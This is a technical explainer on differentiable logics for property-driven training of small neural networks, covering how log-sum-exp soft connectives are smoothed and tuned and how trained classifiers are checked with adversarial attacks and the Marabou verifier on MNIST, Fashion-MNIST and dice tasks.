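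In words, either the person becomes safe during the earlier stretch, or the robot stays near throughout that stretch and the person becomes safe during the later one. For a scan, joining three stretches must give the same result however the program groups them. If the program joins the last two first, it uses "and" to combine A₁ with a maximum, and if it joins the first two first, it combines A₁ with each part of that maximum separately. The two results agree because "and" distributes over "or" for exact minimum and maximum.

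Log-sum-exp breaks the distributive law, so the grouping of time steps changes the answer. If "near" and "safe" both score 0 at three time steps and p = 1, the "until" score is +0.08 when the first two steps are joined first and −0.05 when the last two are. The exact score is 0 either way. A parallel scan regroups its operands to save time, so with log-sum-exp, whether a signal passes could depend on how the program divides up the work.

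Alcan therefore computes smooth "until" separately. It finds the exact score for each moment at which the person might become safe, then softens only the final maximum over these moments. The result can be too high by up to log(n)/p for n possible moments, but never too low. Computation and memory use grow with the square of the signal's length when the window covers the whole signal. Alcan does not yet include a faster method.

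ScanSTL's largest speed gains are for exact scores. On a CPU, it computed scores 243 times as fast as STLCG++ and gradients 104 times as fast (geometric means over nine specifications with 512-step signals). On a GPU, its advantage was smaller, and STLCG++ was faster for "always" and "eventually" on signals of 128 and 512 steps.

Fast exact scores make it practical to soften only the short lists in a specification. In one of Alcan's experiments, a simulated robot dog had to escort a person to safety, visit two places, avoid a forbidden area and return to its dock. The program computed each of the five clauses exactly over time and applied log-sum-exp, with p = 10, only to the "and" joining them. This lowers the score by at most log(5)/10 ≈ 0.16 for a mission of any length. Softening an "always" over 500 steps would lower it by up to 0.62. Within a clause, the gradient still reaches only one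 time step, but that was enough to repair the faulty plans. For 500 steps, ScanSTL took 7 milliseconds on average to find a plan that passed the exact check, while STLCG took 11 seconds.

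## Setting the hardness and watching the gradients

A hardness of 10 keeps the soft "and" in Alcan's escort mission within 0.16 of the exact score, and a hardness of 100 would keep it within 0.016. The drawback of going that high is that as the hardness p grows, the gradient shifts more abruptly from one operand to another, and operands other than the smallest receive less of it.

### What a smaller error costs

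Curvature, the second derivative, measures how fast the gradient changes. For the log-sum-exp "and", the gradient consists of the softmax weights wᵢ. Suppose the scores move in a direction v, a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. The slope in that direction is Σ wᵢvᵢ. Differentiating once more gives

−p [Σ wᵢvᵢ² − (Σ wᵢvᵢ)²].

The bracket is the variance of the numbers vᵢ under the weights wᵢ. Numbers in an interval of length r have variance at most r²/4. Two entries of v differ by at most √2, because their squares add up to at most 1, so the variance is at most 1/2 and the curvature is at most p/2 in size.

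Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves this bound for a family of distance measures and shows that no smaller constant works. The curvature approaches p/2 when two operands tie for the extreme value and the rest are far from it. Many earlier papers assumed p, twice the true value, and one reported p/4, which is too low.

The curvature drops quickly away from ties. With two operands at p = 10, it is 5 at a tie and about 0.13 when one operand exceeds the other by 0.5.

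In the example of the two scores w and 1 − w, gradient ascent on the exact minimum with a step size of 0.1 jumped between w = 0.45 and w = 0.55 forever. Log-sum-exp gives the soft minimum of these scores a curvature of p at the tie, because both scores depend on w. Gradient ascent settles only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature, so a step size of 0.1 requires p to be below 20. At p = 10, the first step from 0.45 lands at 0.496. At p = 40, w ends up alternating between about 0.452 and 0.548, almost the same as with the exact minimum.

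In a network, the curvature also depends on how sensitive the margins are to the weights. The 2015 paper *A Computational Framework for Multivariate Convex Regression and its Variants* bounds the curvature of a smoothed maximum of linear functions. For a tolerated error ε, the bound is proportional to 1/ε and to the square of the linear map's largest stretching factor, so doubling the margins' sensitivity to the weights quadruples the bound.

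Even so, Yurii Nesterov showed in 2005 that minimising a smooth substitute for a function with kinks is often faster than minimising the function itself. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021) gives the orders of magnitude for convex functions. A method that uses only values and gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the minimum of a function with kinks. On a smooth function with curvature C, it needs on the order of √(C/ε) steps. A substitute with an error of about ε has a curvature of about 1/ε, so minimising it takes about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. A network's loss is not convex, so these step counts do not carry over, but the limit on the step size near a tie does.

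### Whether another formula could do better

For log-sum-exp, the largest error is log(n)/p and the largest curvature is p/2, so their product is log(n)/2 at any hardness p. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *The Optimal Smoothings of Sublinear Functions and Convex Cones*, prove more generally that rescaling any smooth substitute for the maximum multiplies its error by some factor and divides its curvature by the same factor. Changing p therefore reduces one only by increasing the other in proportion, and reducing their product requires a different formula.

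They also find the best one. At curvature β, the smallest possible error for n operands is (1 − 1/n)/(4β), counting errors in both directions. Log-sum-exp, shifted by a constant so that it errs equally both ways, reaches log(n)/(4β). That is 1.4 times the optimum for two operands and 4.7 times for a hundred. (Samakhoana and Grimmer give log-sum-exp twice its true curvature, which would double the gap.)

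The optimum is a poor choice for a logical loss. One formula that attains it uses the weights that minimise Σ wᵢaᵢ + Σ wᵢ²/(2β). For scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 at β = 5, those weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas log-sum-exp at the same curvature gives 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0002. The first formula's third weight is exactly zero, so the shadowing problem returns.

Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, reach a similar fork from another direction. They study rules that turn d scores into weights, and call a rule δ-approximate if the weighted average comes within δ of the maximum. Exponential weights achieve this with a hardness of log(d)/δ. How smooth they are depends on what one measures:

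- If smoothness means that no weight changes by a large factor, exponential weights are the best possible up to a constant. Their sensitivity is below 2 log(d)/δ, and no δ-approximate rule gets below (log(d) − 2)/(4δ).
- If only the absolute change in the weights matters, a piecewise linear rule does better. For most ways of measuring distance its sensitivity is of order 1/δ, without the logarithm, and it gives zero weight to every option more than δ below the best.

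Epasto and colleagues also prove that no rule can produce those zeros and keep relative changes bounded. Their results are about the weights and the weighted average, not the log-sum-exp score, but the weights are that score's gradient. An engineer who wants every operand to get some of the gradient therefore has good reason to accept the extra log(n).

### The hardness has units

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the log-sum-exp result by 10 and has the same effect on the weights as multiplying p by 10:

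S(10a, at hardness p) = 10 · S(a, at hardness 10p).

If scores are in metres, p is measured in "per metre", so p = 10 is only meaningful with a unit. For margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 metres at p = 10, the gradient shares are 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0002. If the same margins are expressed in centimetres and p stays at 10, the second share drops to about 10⁻⁴⁴. In kilometres, all three shares are close to a third.

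Mixed units do more damage. Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall and keep its battery above 20%, but it is 0.1 metres too close and its battery is 5 percentage points too low. The margins are −0.1 and −5, so at p = 10 the wall constraint's share of the gradient is about 5 × 10⁻²². If the program stores the charge as a fraction, the margins for the same state are −0.1 and −0.05, and the wall constraint's share is 62%.

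The solution is to divide each margin by an amount that represents an equally serious violation, say 0.2 metres and 10 percentage points. Both margins are then −0.5, and the two requirements share the gradient equally. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change a margin's sign, so the specification keeps its meaning.

Power means and the piecewise exponential formula do not depend on the unit, but Epasto and colleagues note that no scale-invariant rule can guarantee a fixed additive error.

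A classifier's logits usually grow during training as the network becomes more confident, which changes the scale of the margins. If all margins quadruple, a fixed p = 1 acts on the new margins as p = 4 would have acted on the old ones.

### Following the gradient through a nested formula

Each soft connective passes its gradient to its inputs in proportion to their weights. An atom's share of the whole gradient is therefore the product of the shares along the path from the outermost connective to that atom.

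Suppose the scores in "(A or B) and (C or D)" are A = 0.5, B = 0, C = 0 and D = −3. B is 0.5 below A, so at p = 10 the soft maximum gives B a share of e⁻⁵/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.0067 of the first bracket's gradient. The first bracket is 0.5 above the second, so the soft minimum gives the first bracket the same share of the total gradient. B therefore receives 0.0067² ≈ 0.000045 of the total, while C receives 0.993, about 22,000 times as much.

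The table gives the share of an operand that is 0.5 behind a single rival at every level.

| Hardness | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.072 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.0058 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 0.0000003 |

Log-sum-exp's derivatives are always positive, but a share of 0.000045 is negligible beside the random variation between mini-batches. Flinkow and colleagues' conclusion that every subformula influences the optimiser, however far behind it is, therefore doesn't hold in practice. Adam and similar optimisers take larger steps for weights that receive small gradients, but this helps little here because the same weights in a network usually also receive large gradients from the leading operands.

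This matters more for "or" than for "and". In an "and", the operands that receive little gradient are the ones with higher scores. Training raises the lowest score until it catches up with the next lowest, then starts raising that one too. In an "or", training raises the highest score, so the gap widens. At p = 10, a disjunct that starts 0.5 behind may never receive enough gradient to catch up, even if it would have been much easier to satisfy. The same dependence on the starting point made the exact maximum fail in the clustering and digit tasks. Since the hardness can be set separately for each connective, it makes sense to keep it lower for "or" than for "and".

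### When satisfied constraints keep pulling

Lowering p has a drawback too, because it shifts gradient from failed comparisons to ones that already hold. On the coat picture, the margins over the boot, the sneaker and the sandal are −0.6, 0.8 and 2.5. The failed comparison, with the boot, gets 77% of the gradient at p = 1 but only 38% at p = 0.1.

Even a high p does not reduce the total gradient once the whole formula holds, because the weights of log-sum-exp always add up to 1. A picture with margins of 8, 9 and 10 therefore produces the same total gradient on the logits as one that violates every constraint. Flinkow and colleagues write that gradients should decrease as constraints become satisfied, without vanishing. In their logic, one operand's share of the gradient decreases relative to the others, but the total stays the same.

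The remaining gradient helps the search for the worst input, but in the weight update it can waste effort on easy pictures.

A softened comparison lies between these extremes. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, in *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, replace DL2's penalty for a comparison with softplus, a smooth curve that is almost flat on one side and almost straight on the other. As a score, an atom with margin a becomes

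−(1/q) log(1 + exp(−q a)),

where q is the atom's own hardness. This is exactly the log-sum-exp "and" of a and 0. At q = 10 it behaves as follows.

| Margin | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | −0.069 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.0007 | 0.007 |

A violated atom is scored almost as before, and one satisfied by a wide margin scores close to 0. But every satisfied atom still has a small positive score, up to log(2)/q at the border, so a check for whether an "and" of such atoms scores 0 will never succeed. The formula also has an offset that moves the bend. Shifting it by 0.2 towards violation cuts the score at the border from 0.069 to 0.013, but it also lowers the scores of small violations.

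Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan combined softplus atoms with smooth connectives on the dice task, and a verifier then proved the specification for all 66 test pictures it reported on. The verifier proved the specification for none of the pictures under DL2 or either of two fuzzy logics. The new logic changed both the atoms and the connectives, so the result does not show how much softplus contributed.

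A program could also use plain margins when searching for the worst picture, where their slope is useful, and softplus when updating the weights. This combination has not yet been tested.

### A procedure for choosing p

The error sets a lower limit on p and the gradient sets an upper one. An engineer can work out both from the specification and a few batches of data:

1. Put all atoms on comparable scales.
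2. Record the scores at every connective, and find the typical gap g between the leading operand and the ones that training should still reach. For a nested formula, add up the gaps along the path.
3. Decide on the smallest useful ratio r between the gradient of such an operand and that of the leader. The ratio is exp(−pg), so p should be at most log(1/r)/g.
4. If a decision depends on the soft score, choose a tolerated error ε. For one connective, p should be at least log(n)/ε. For a nested formula, replace log(n) with the sum of the logarithms along the worst path.
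5. If the limits leave room, start near the lower one, where the curvature is smallest. If they conflict, train at the upper limit from step 3 and judge the network by the exact score.

The limits on p often conflict. In the coat example, the sneaker is 1.4 behind the boot. Giving it at least 5% of the boot's gradient requires p ≤ 2.1, while keeping the error below 0.1 with three operands requires p ≥ 11. At p = 2 the shares are 0.941, 0.057 and 0.002, which split the gradient reasonably. At p = 11 the sneaker's share is about 0.0000002.

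The worst-case error may overstate the problem for a particular picture. For log-sum-exp, the definition of the weights gives

exact minimum − soft minimum = (1/p) log(1/w),

where w is the largest weight. At p = 2 the boot's share of 0.941 means an error of 0.03, far below the worst case of 0.55. A training program computes these weights anyway, so it can log the largest one at each connective and get the actual error for free. The same log shows shadowing: if the largest weight exceeds 0.999 at nearly every step, the connective is practically exact.

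### Raising the hardness during training

When the limits conflict, one compromise is to anneal p, starting low so that many operands receive gradient and raising it so that the final loss is close to the exact one. Kapoor and colleagues call this common practice in deep learning. Badreddine and colleagues raised the hardness of "or" and "exists" in logLTN linearly from 1 to 4 over training, and used a range of 1 to 6 for the power means in the systems they compared it with. They recommend a schedule to balance exploring alternatives with committing to one.

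There is little evidence that the schedule itself helps. Badreddine and colleagues showed that a soft maximum works better than an exact one, but they did not compare their schedule with a fixed hardness, and Kapoor and colleagues cite no test of the schedule. Alcan repaired the robot dog's plans with p fixed at 10. The argument for annealing is strongest for "or", where an early commitment to one operand is hard to reverse. For "and", the weakest operand changes as training proceeds, so a moderate fixed p may work as well.

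Annealing also affects the choice of step size, because the curvature near ties rises with p. A step size that worked at p = 1 may be four times too large at p = 4. The loss also changes with p even if the network does not. Three tied margins of 0 have a log-sum-exp score of −1.10 at p = 1 and −0.27 at p = 4, so part of any fall in the loss comes from the schedule. The exact score does not depend on p, so it can be compared across the whole run.

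Since growing logits raise the effective hardness on their own, a classifier may need a gentler schedule than the numbers suggest, or none.

### Computing the exponentials

Large violations can make the exponentials overflow. Training can also break when the network satisfies the specification by too wide a margin. If every margin in an "and" is 11 at p = 10, for example, every exponential is e⁻¹¹⁰, which rounds to 0. The program then takes the logarithm of 0, gets an infinite score, and divides 0 by 0 when it computes the gradient.

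Shifting the scores by the smallest margin, the usual remedy for overflow, also prevents this failure, because the sum then lies between 1 and n. Badreddine and colleagues build the shift into their formula, and the standard libraries offer it as a ready-made function. To combine two scores at a time, Alcan uses a stabilised version of the same calculation, which for a maximum amounts to

max(u, v) + (1/p) log(1 + exp(−p|u − v|)).

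Even with the shift, an operand's exponential rounds to 0 once p times its gap from the leading operand exceeds about 104, and the operand then receives no gradient. At p = 10 this happens at a gap of about 10.4, which can easily occur when the operands are unscaled logits or are measured in centimetres. Shadow-lifting then fails in the program, although it holds in exact arithmetic.

Programs that process many time windows at once also have to fill the places outside each window. An infinite score is the logical filler because it drops out of the minimum or maximum, but infinities can make the derivative undefined. Alcan's smooth operators therefore use very large finite numbers, such as ±10⁹ for "until". Alcan warns that these fillers can affect the result when scores or temperatures are extreme. With p = 10⁻⁹, for example, a filler at 10⁹ would still have 37% of the weight of a real score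 near 0.

### Balancing logic against prediction

Hardness controls how the logical gradient is divided among the atoms, while the weight λ sets the size of that gradient relative to the prediction gradient. Alcan's controller uses a fixed weight of 0.15 for its logical cost. Flinkow and colleagues use a rule that keeps the weighted logical gradient half as long as the prediction gradient (α = 0.5). They adapted it from GradNorm, a 2018 method for training one network on several tasks, and used the same α for every logic without tuning it.

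Let θ be the angle between the two gradients. A small descent step along their sum lowers the prediction loss if 1 + α cos θ is positive, which is always true for α = 0.5. It lowers the logical loss only if α + cos θ is positive. At α = 0.5, the step therefore raises the logical loss when the gradients are more than 120° apart. With α = 1, both losses fall unless the gradients are exactly opposed. With α above 1, the logical loss always falls, but the prediction loss can rise when the gradients conflict strongly.

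The rule can fail when either gradient is very small. If the logical gradient is almost zero, as under DL2 when nearly every picture passes, λ becomes huge and the few remaining violations get the full half share. If it is exactly zero, the program divides by zero unless it adds a small constant to the denominator. Log-sum-exp makes this less likely because its weights always add up to 1. Late in training, the prediction gradient may shrink to a hundredth of its original length. The scaled logical gradient then shrinks with it, even if the network still breaks the specification.

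Balancing also does not remove the need to scale the atoms. It cancels a factor of 10 applied to the finished score, but the same factor applied to the margins inside the formula still changes the effective hardness, and therefore each atom's share of the gradient.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest operand alternates and the loss stops falling | Step too large for the curvature near a tie | Smaller steps or lower p |
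| One requirement gets all the gradient from the start | Margins in different units | Divide each margin by a comparable violation |
| One branch of an "or" never improves | Its share shrinks as the leader rises | Lower p for "or", at least early on |
| Margins keep growing on pictures that already pass | The log-sum-exp gradient never fades | Softplus atoms in the weight update |
| The exact score passes but the soft score stays below 0 | Softplus charge or the log(n)/p offset | Judge by the exact score |
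| The loss becomes infinite or undefined | Overflow, underflow or infinite fillers | Shifted exponentials and finite fillers |
| The loss falls during annealing but the exact score does not rise | The schedule changes the loss | Plot the exact score |
| The prediction loss falls while the logical loss rises | Gradients in conflict at a low α | Raise α |
| λ suddenly becomes huge | Almost no logical gradient left | Cap λ |

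## Testing whether the trained network obeys the specification

Flinkow and colleagues used DL2 to train five small networks on MNIST to keep the true class's logit at 0.7 or above, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.1. They then attacked the test pictures, using the DL2 loss to guide the search, and found no violations, so the logical loss was exactly 0 at every picture the attack returned. But when they ran a formal verifier on a sample of the test pictures, it found violations for 47% of them on average, proved the property for 24% and ran out of time on the rest.

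A low logical loss is weak evidence that the network obeys the specification. The training program computes the loss only on the pictures its search has found, and it averages the results, so a few failures barely change the loss. With soft connectives, the loss can also differ in sign from the exact score. Testing therefore checks whether the formula is true or false on pictures held back from training.

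### Random samples, attacks and proofs

Researchers use three measures, listed here from the least to the most rigorous:

- Constraint accuracy is the share of randomly altered pictures that satisfy the specification.
- Constraint security is the share of test pictures on which an attack such as PGD fails to find a violation in the cube.
- Verified satisfaction is the share of test pictures for which a formal verifier proves that the cube contains no violation.

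Random sampling misses most violations when the input has many dimensions. If a margin depends equally strongly on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the worst alteration shifts it about 48 times as far as a typical random one, because random changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. An attack is a much harder test because it follows the gradient towards a violation, but it can still miss one if its starting point or step size is poor.

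The three measures can differ widely. On the dice specification "exactly one face from each opposite pair", networks trained with log-sum-exp passed on 96% of random pictures and withstood the attack on 50%, but the verifier could prove the specification for only 15%.

The true share of safe pictures is at least the share the verifier proves safe and at most the security, the share on which the attack finds no violation.

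Even a proof covers only the cube around one test picture. Flinkow and colleagues point out in their 2024 comparison that verifying all 10,000 MNIST test pictures would guarantee nothing about a new one.

### How the verifier reaches a proof

Flinkow and colleagues used Marabou, an open-source verifier, to search for inputs that break the specification. For the picture of a coat, this takes three searches, each for a nearby picture that the network rates higher as one type of shoe (sandal, sneaker or ankle boot) than as a coat. If Marabou proves that no such picture exists for any of the three, the specification holds throughout the cube.

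The search is possible because these networks are piecewise linear. Each hidden neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can decide whether a violation exists. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that the program first calculates bounds on every neuron's input over the cube, which settles the state of many neurons. It then picks an undecided neuron, treats its two states as separate cases and tightens the bounds in each. With enough time, this always gives the right answer, but each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so some checks time out.

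Marabou can also record a certificate that no violation exists, which a separate checker confirms. In version 2.0, this worked with only some of Marabou's features.

If engineers write a specification once for training and again for verification, the two versions may not mean the same thing. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, present a language that removes this risk by compiling one specification into both a training loss and a set of queries for the verifier Marabou. They proved in the proof assistant Agda that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent. In their example, a network steers a car along a road six metres wide in a shifting side wind. An Agda proof shows that the car stays on the road if the network's output satisfies a certain linear inequality, and Marabou proves that the output satisfies it.

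The equivalence proof does not extend to the log-sum-exp results, because Daggitt and colleagues list only DL2 and four fuzzy logics for training, and Flinkow and colleagues computed their losses with their own library. Vehicle is also limited to linear constraints because Marabou is. The proofs treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds them. Daggitt and colleagues note that this mismatch has already undermined the soundness of some verifiers.

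### The 2026 experiments

Flinkow and colleagues compared log-sum-exp with DL2, four fuzzy logics, and the smooth STL connective of Varnai and Dimarogonas. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and 340 photographs of dice, 68 of them kept for testing. Each network had two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by two fully connected layers. They kept the networks this small so that Marabou could verify them. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

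Training ran for 100 epochs (passes through the data) from each of five random seeds. Every logic used the same settings and gradient balancing, with no separate tuning. Marabou checked a fixed random sample of the test pictures, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The baseline networks were trained on labels alone, without a logical loss or adversarial pictures.

The first table shows the results for the clothing and footwear specification, in per cent, with the standard deviation over the seeds. "Own attack" is the security when the attack uses the loss that the network was trained with. "Common attack" is the security when the attack uses log-sum-exp for every network.

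| Training | Accuracy | Own attack | Common attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 87.4 ± 0.5 | – | 35.8 ± 11.1 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 ± 2.5 |
| DL2 | 86.9 ± 0.8 | 99.8 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 7.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 ± 11.8 |
| Smooth STL, ν = 1 | 87.0 ± 0.7 | 99.8 ± 0.0 | 58.3 ± 7.3 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 34.4 ± 10.5 |
| Smooth STL, ν = 10 | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 99.8 ± 0.0 | 56.1 ± 6.8 | 26.6 ± 11.7 | 34.8 ± 7.2 |
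| Log-sum-exp, p = 1 | 84.4 ± 1.2 | 99.4 ± 0.2 | 99.4 ± 0.2 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 2.0 ± 2.4 |
| Log-sum-exp, p = 2 | 84.9 ± 1.3 | 99.0 ± 0.4 | 99.0 ± 0.4 | 90.4 ± 12.6 | 8.2 ± 11.7 |
| Log-sum-exp, p = 5 | 85.2 ± 1.7 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 ± 11.7 |
| Log-sum-exp, p = 10 | 85.3 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 98.9 ± 0.4 | 88.0 ± 11.4 | 10.4 ± 9.8 |

Log-sum-exp outperformed the other logics by far more than differences between random seeds could explain. Networks trained with it were two to three percentage points less accurate than those trained on labels alone.

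A higher hardness did not help, although it brings the loss closer to the exact score. The differences between hardness settings come almost entirely from undecided cases. Marabou found violations on between 0.6% and 1.6% of the pictures at every setting, with no trend. The networks trained at p = 1 were thus easier to verify within 30 seconds, but may not have been any safer. They were possibly easier to verify because p = 1 sets a stricter requirement, under which coat must outscore all the footwear classes combined. The larger margins would then let Marabou settle more pictures from its bounds alone. The ten-point gap between p = 1 and p = 5 is less than two standard errors, so five seeds are too few to confirm even that difference.

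The second table covers classification robustness on MNIST, which requires the true class's logit to stay the largest when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. Both smooth logics used a parameter of 5.

| Training | Accuracy | Own attack | Common attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 97.6 ± 0.4 | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 23.1 ± 20.3 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
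| Gödel | 97.5 ± 0.4 | 94.7 ± 1.6 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 ± 0.3 | 92.3 ± 5.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| Product | 97.6 ± 0.4 | 94.3 ± 3.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| Yager | 97.5 ± 0.6 | 93.3 ± 2.7 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Smooth STL | 97.7 ± 0.5 | 68.5 ± 34.9 | 8.2 ± 3.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 6.2 |
| Log-sum-exp | 96.1 ± 0.8 | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 67.8 ± 4.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

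The results vary widely between runs. DL2's standard deviation is twice its mean, which suggests that a single run produced nearly all of its proofs. Log-sum-exp leads DL2 by about two and a half standard errors. The attack and the verifier also put limits on the true share of safe pictures, which is roughly between 46% and 68% for log-sum-exp and between 10% and 23% for DL2. These ranges do not overlap, so the timeouts cannot explain the difference. On Fashion-MNIST, log-sum-exp reached 23.2 ± 9.6% on the same property, and all the others reached 0%.

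The logic may contribute little to this success. Because the specification compares the true class with itself, the log-sum-exp loss at p = 5 equals one fifth of the cross-entropy computed on logits multiplied by five. Minimising it at the worst nearby picture is therefore standard adversarial training with rescaled logits, a defence that predates these logics. A network trained adversarially without a logical loss would have been a more informative baseline than one trained on labels alone.

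### When the attack uses the training loss

DL2's security on the clothing specification fell from 99.8% to 61.8% when the attack used log-sum-exp instead of DL2's own loss. The networks were the same, so the first figure mostly reflects a weak attack. DL2 also scored 99.8% on random pictures, so the attack with its own loss found no more violations than random sampling did. On MNIST, the Gödel networks passed on 95.3% of random pictures, 94.7% under the attack with their own loss, and 0.3% under the log-sum-exp attack.

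The losses of DL2 and the fuzzy logics are flat wherever the specification holds, so an attack there has no gradient to follow. This also weakens training, which uses the logic's own loss to search for the worst picture. If the search finds no violations, the network has nothing to learn from the logical loss. One of the dice specifications, "Not-Both", only forbids predicting two opposite faces together. On this specification, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the baseline to the last reported digit in accuracy and every verification result, so their logical losses apparently never changed the weights.

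The smooth STL connective's score has a slope even on satisfied pictures, yet the attack that used it also did little better than random sampling on the clothing specification. Flatness therefore does not explain this connective's results. Its wrong-signed gradients could have misdirected the search, but this needs a separate test.

The common attack is also unreliable, because it can miss violations. For networks trained with log-sum-exp on the "exactly one" dice specification, the attack found violations for about half of the pictures, while Marabou found them for 79%.

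For a specification like the clothing one, a tester can search for violations without translating "and" into a loss. A conjunction fails if any conjunct fails, so the tester can attack each comparison separately, using its plain margin as the loss. For a coat, this takes three attacks instead of one.

### Smaller gains on the dice

The third table gives the percentage of pictures with a proof for the remaining specifications, again with a parameter of 5 for both smooth logics. The first two specifications involve a single comparison.

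| Specification | Labels only | DL2 | Smooth STL | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True logit at least 0.7, MNIST | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
| True logit at least 0.6, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |
| Never both opposite faces, dice | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 69.7 ± 17.4 |
| Exactly one of each opposite pair, dice | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

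Log-sum-exp leads to exactly as many proofs as smooth STL on the single comparison. It has no clear lead on "Not-Both" either, where the best settings gave 82.9% for log-sum-exp (p = 2) and 82.4% for smooth STL (ν = 1). Flinkow and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that log-sum-exp leads to substantially more proofs than any other logic on every constraint in their main list.

No logic achieved much on "exactly one", a harder specification. Marabou proved it for about ten of the 68 test pictures after training with log-sum-exp, compared with about four for the baseline. Given the spread between seeds, this difference could be chance. DL2 and all four fuzzy logics did slightly worse than the baseline.

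A network can satisfy "Not-Both" by predicting neither face on the altered pictures. "Exactly one" rules this out by also requiring "one or six", which may be why it shows almost no gain. It is the only specification in these experiments where "or" matters and the network can't use a similar shortcut, so the strong results above are mostly about "and".

### Range, slope and softness

A requirement such as "the true logit is at least 0.7" contains no "and" or "or", so it doesn't use soft connectives. Smooth STL and log-sum-exp give it the same score, so their results are identical. Both still lead DL2 by 69 percentage points on MNIST and 84 on Fashion-MNIST.

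Flinkow and colleagues suggest two reasons: unbounded scores match the range of cross-entropy, and their gradients do not vanish. For this property, DL2's loss equals the other two as long as the comparison fails. Once the comparison holds, DL2's loss stays at 0, while the others continue to fall as the margin grows. The whole gap therefore comes from what happens after that point, either in the search for the worst picture or in the weight update.

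This gap may overstate the benefit for other specifications. Adding the same constant to all ten logits leaves cross-entropy unchanged but raises the true logit. A network can therefore lower the unbounded loss indefinitely by raising every logit together, without getting better at telling the digits apart. With DL2, this stops lowering the loss as soon as the search finds no violation. The clothing specification compares logits with each other, so raising them all together would not lower its loss.

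Smooth STL and log-sum-exp have the same range and use the same atoms, so they differ only in the connective. On the clothing specification, log-sum-exp led by about 60 points. The degree of softness is unlikely to be the cause, because at ν = 10, margins from 1 to 10 give the STL formula an effective hardness from 10 down to 1, and log-sum-exp did well in that same range. Flinkow and colleagues point instead to the STL formula's gradient, which differs more from the exact connective's gradient than log-sum-exp's does.

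Among the fuzzy logics, Gödel uses exact minimum and maximum, Yager approximates them smoothly, and the product logic does neither. All three produce scores between 0 and 1, and their results were equally poor. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive about the separate effect of approximating minimum and maximum, because the effect of the score range may hide it.

They are less cautious about shadow-lifting and say that the results confirm the hypothesis of Varnai and Dimarogonas, but the evidence is mixed. The product "and" is shadow-lifting above 0 but still failed on MNIST along with the other fuzzy logics. DL2 is also shadow-lifting but did no better than the fuzzy logics on "exactly one".

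The experiments also lack the most direct control, which would apply the exact minimum and maximum to unbounded margins. Log-sum-exp at p = 10 comes closest. At that setting, a comparison whose margin is half a unit above the weakest one's gets less than 1% as much gradient, yet Marabou proved the clothing specification for 88% of the pictures. This suggests that the exact minimum might also do well on unbounded margins.

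### What earlier comparisons found

The group's previous studies did not include log-sum-exp, but each compared the exact minimum with other conjunctions. In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on German traffic signs. Their rule required the total probability of each group of related signs, such as speed limits, to be very high or very low. They tested the networks only on unaltered pictures. In 2024, they repeated the task with a search for counterexamples and tested the networks with attacks.

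*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) studies a gliding drone that steers by shifting its centre of mass. One rule required the network's output to stay between two limits whenever the drone was near its planned path at a suitable angle. The table shows how often, in per cent, the network trained with each logic met the specification.

| Task and measure | Exact minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Yager | DL2 |
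|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs 2023, unaltered pictures | 74.2 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| Traffic signs 2024, security | 93.6 | 92.8 | 94.2 | 93.1 | 88.6 |
| Drone 2025, security | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 85.9 | 95.3 |
| Dice 2026, exactly one, proved | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

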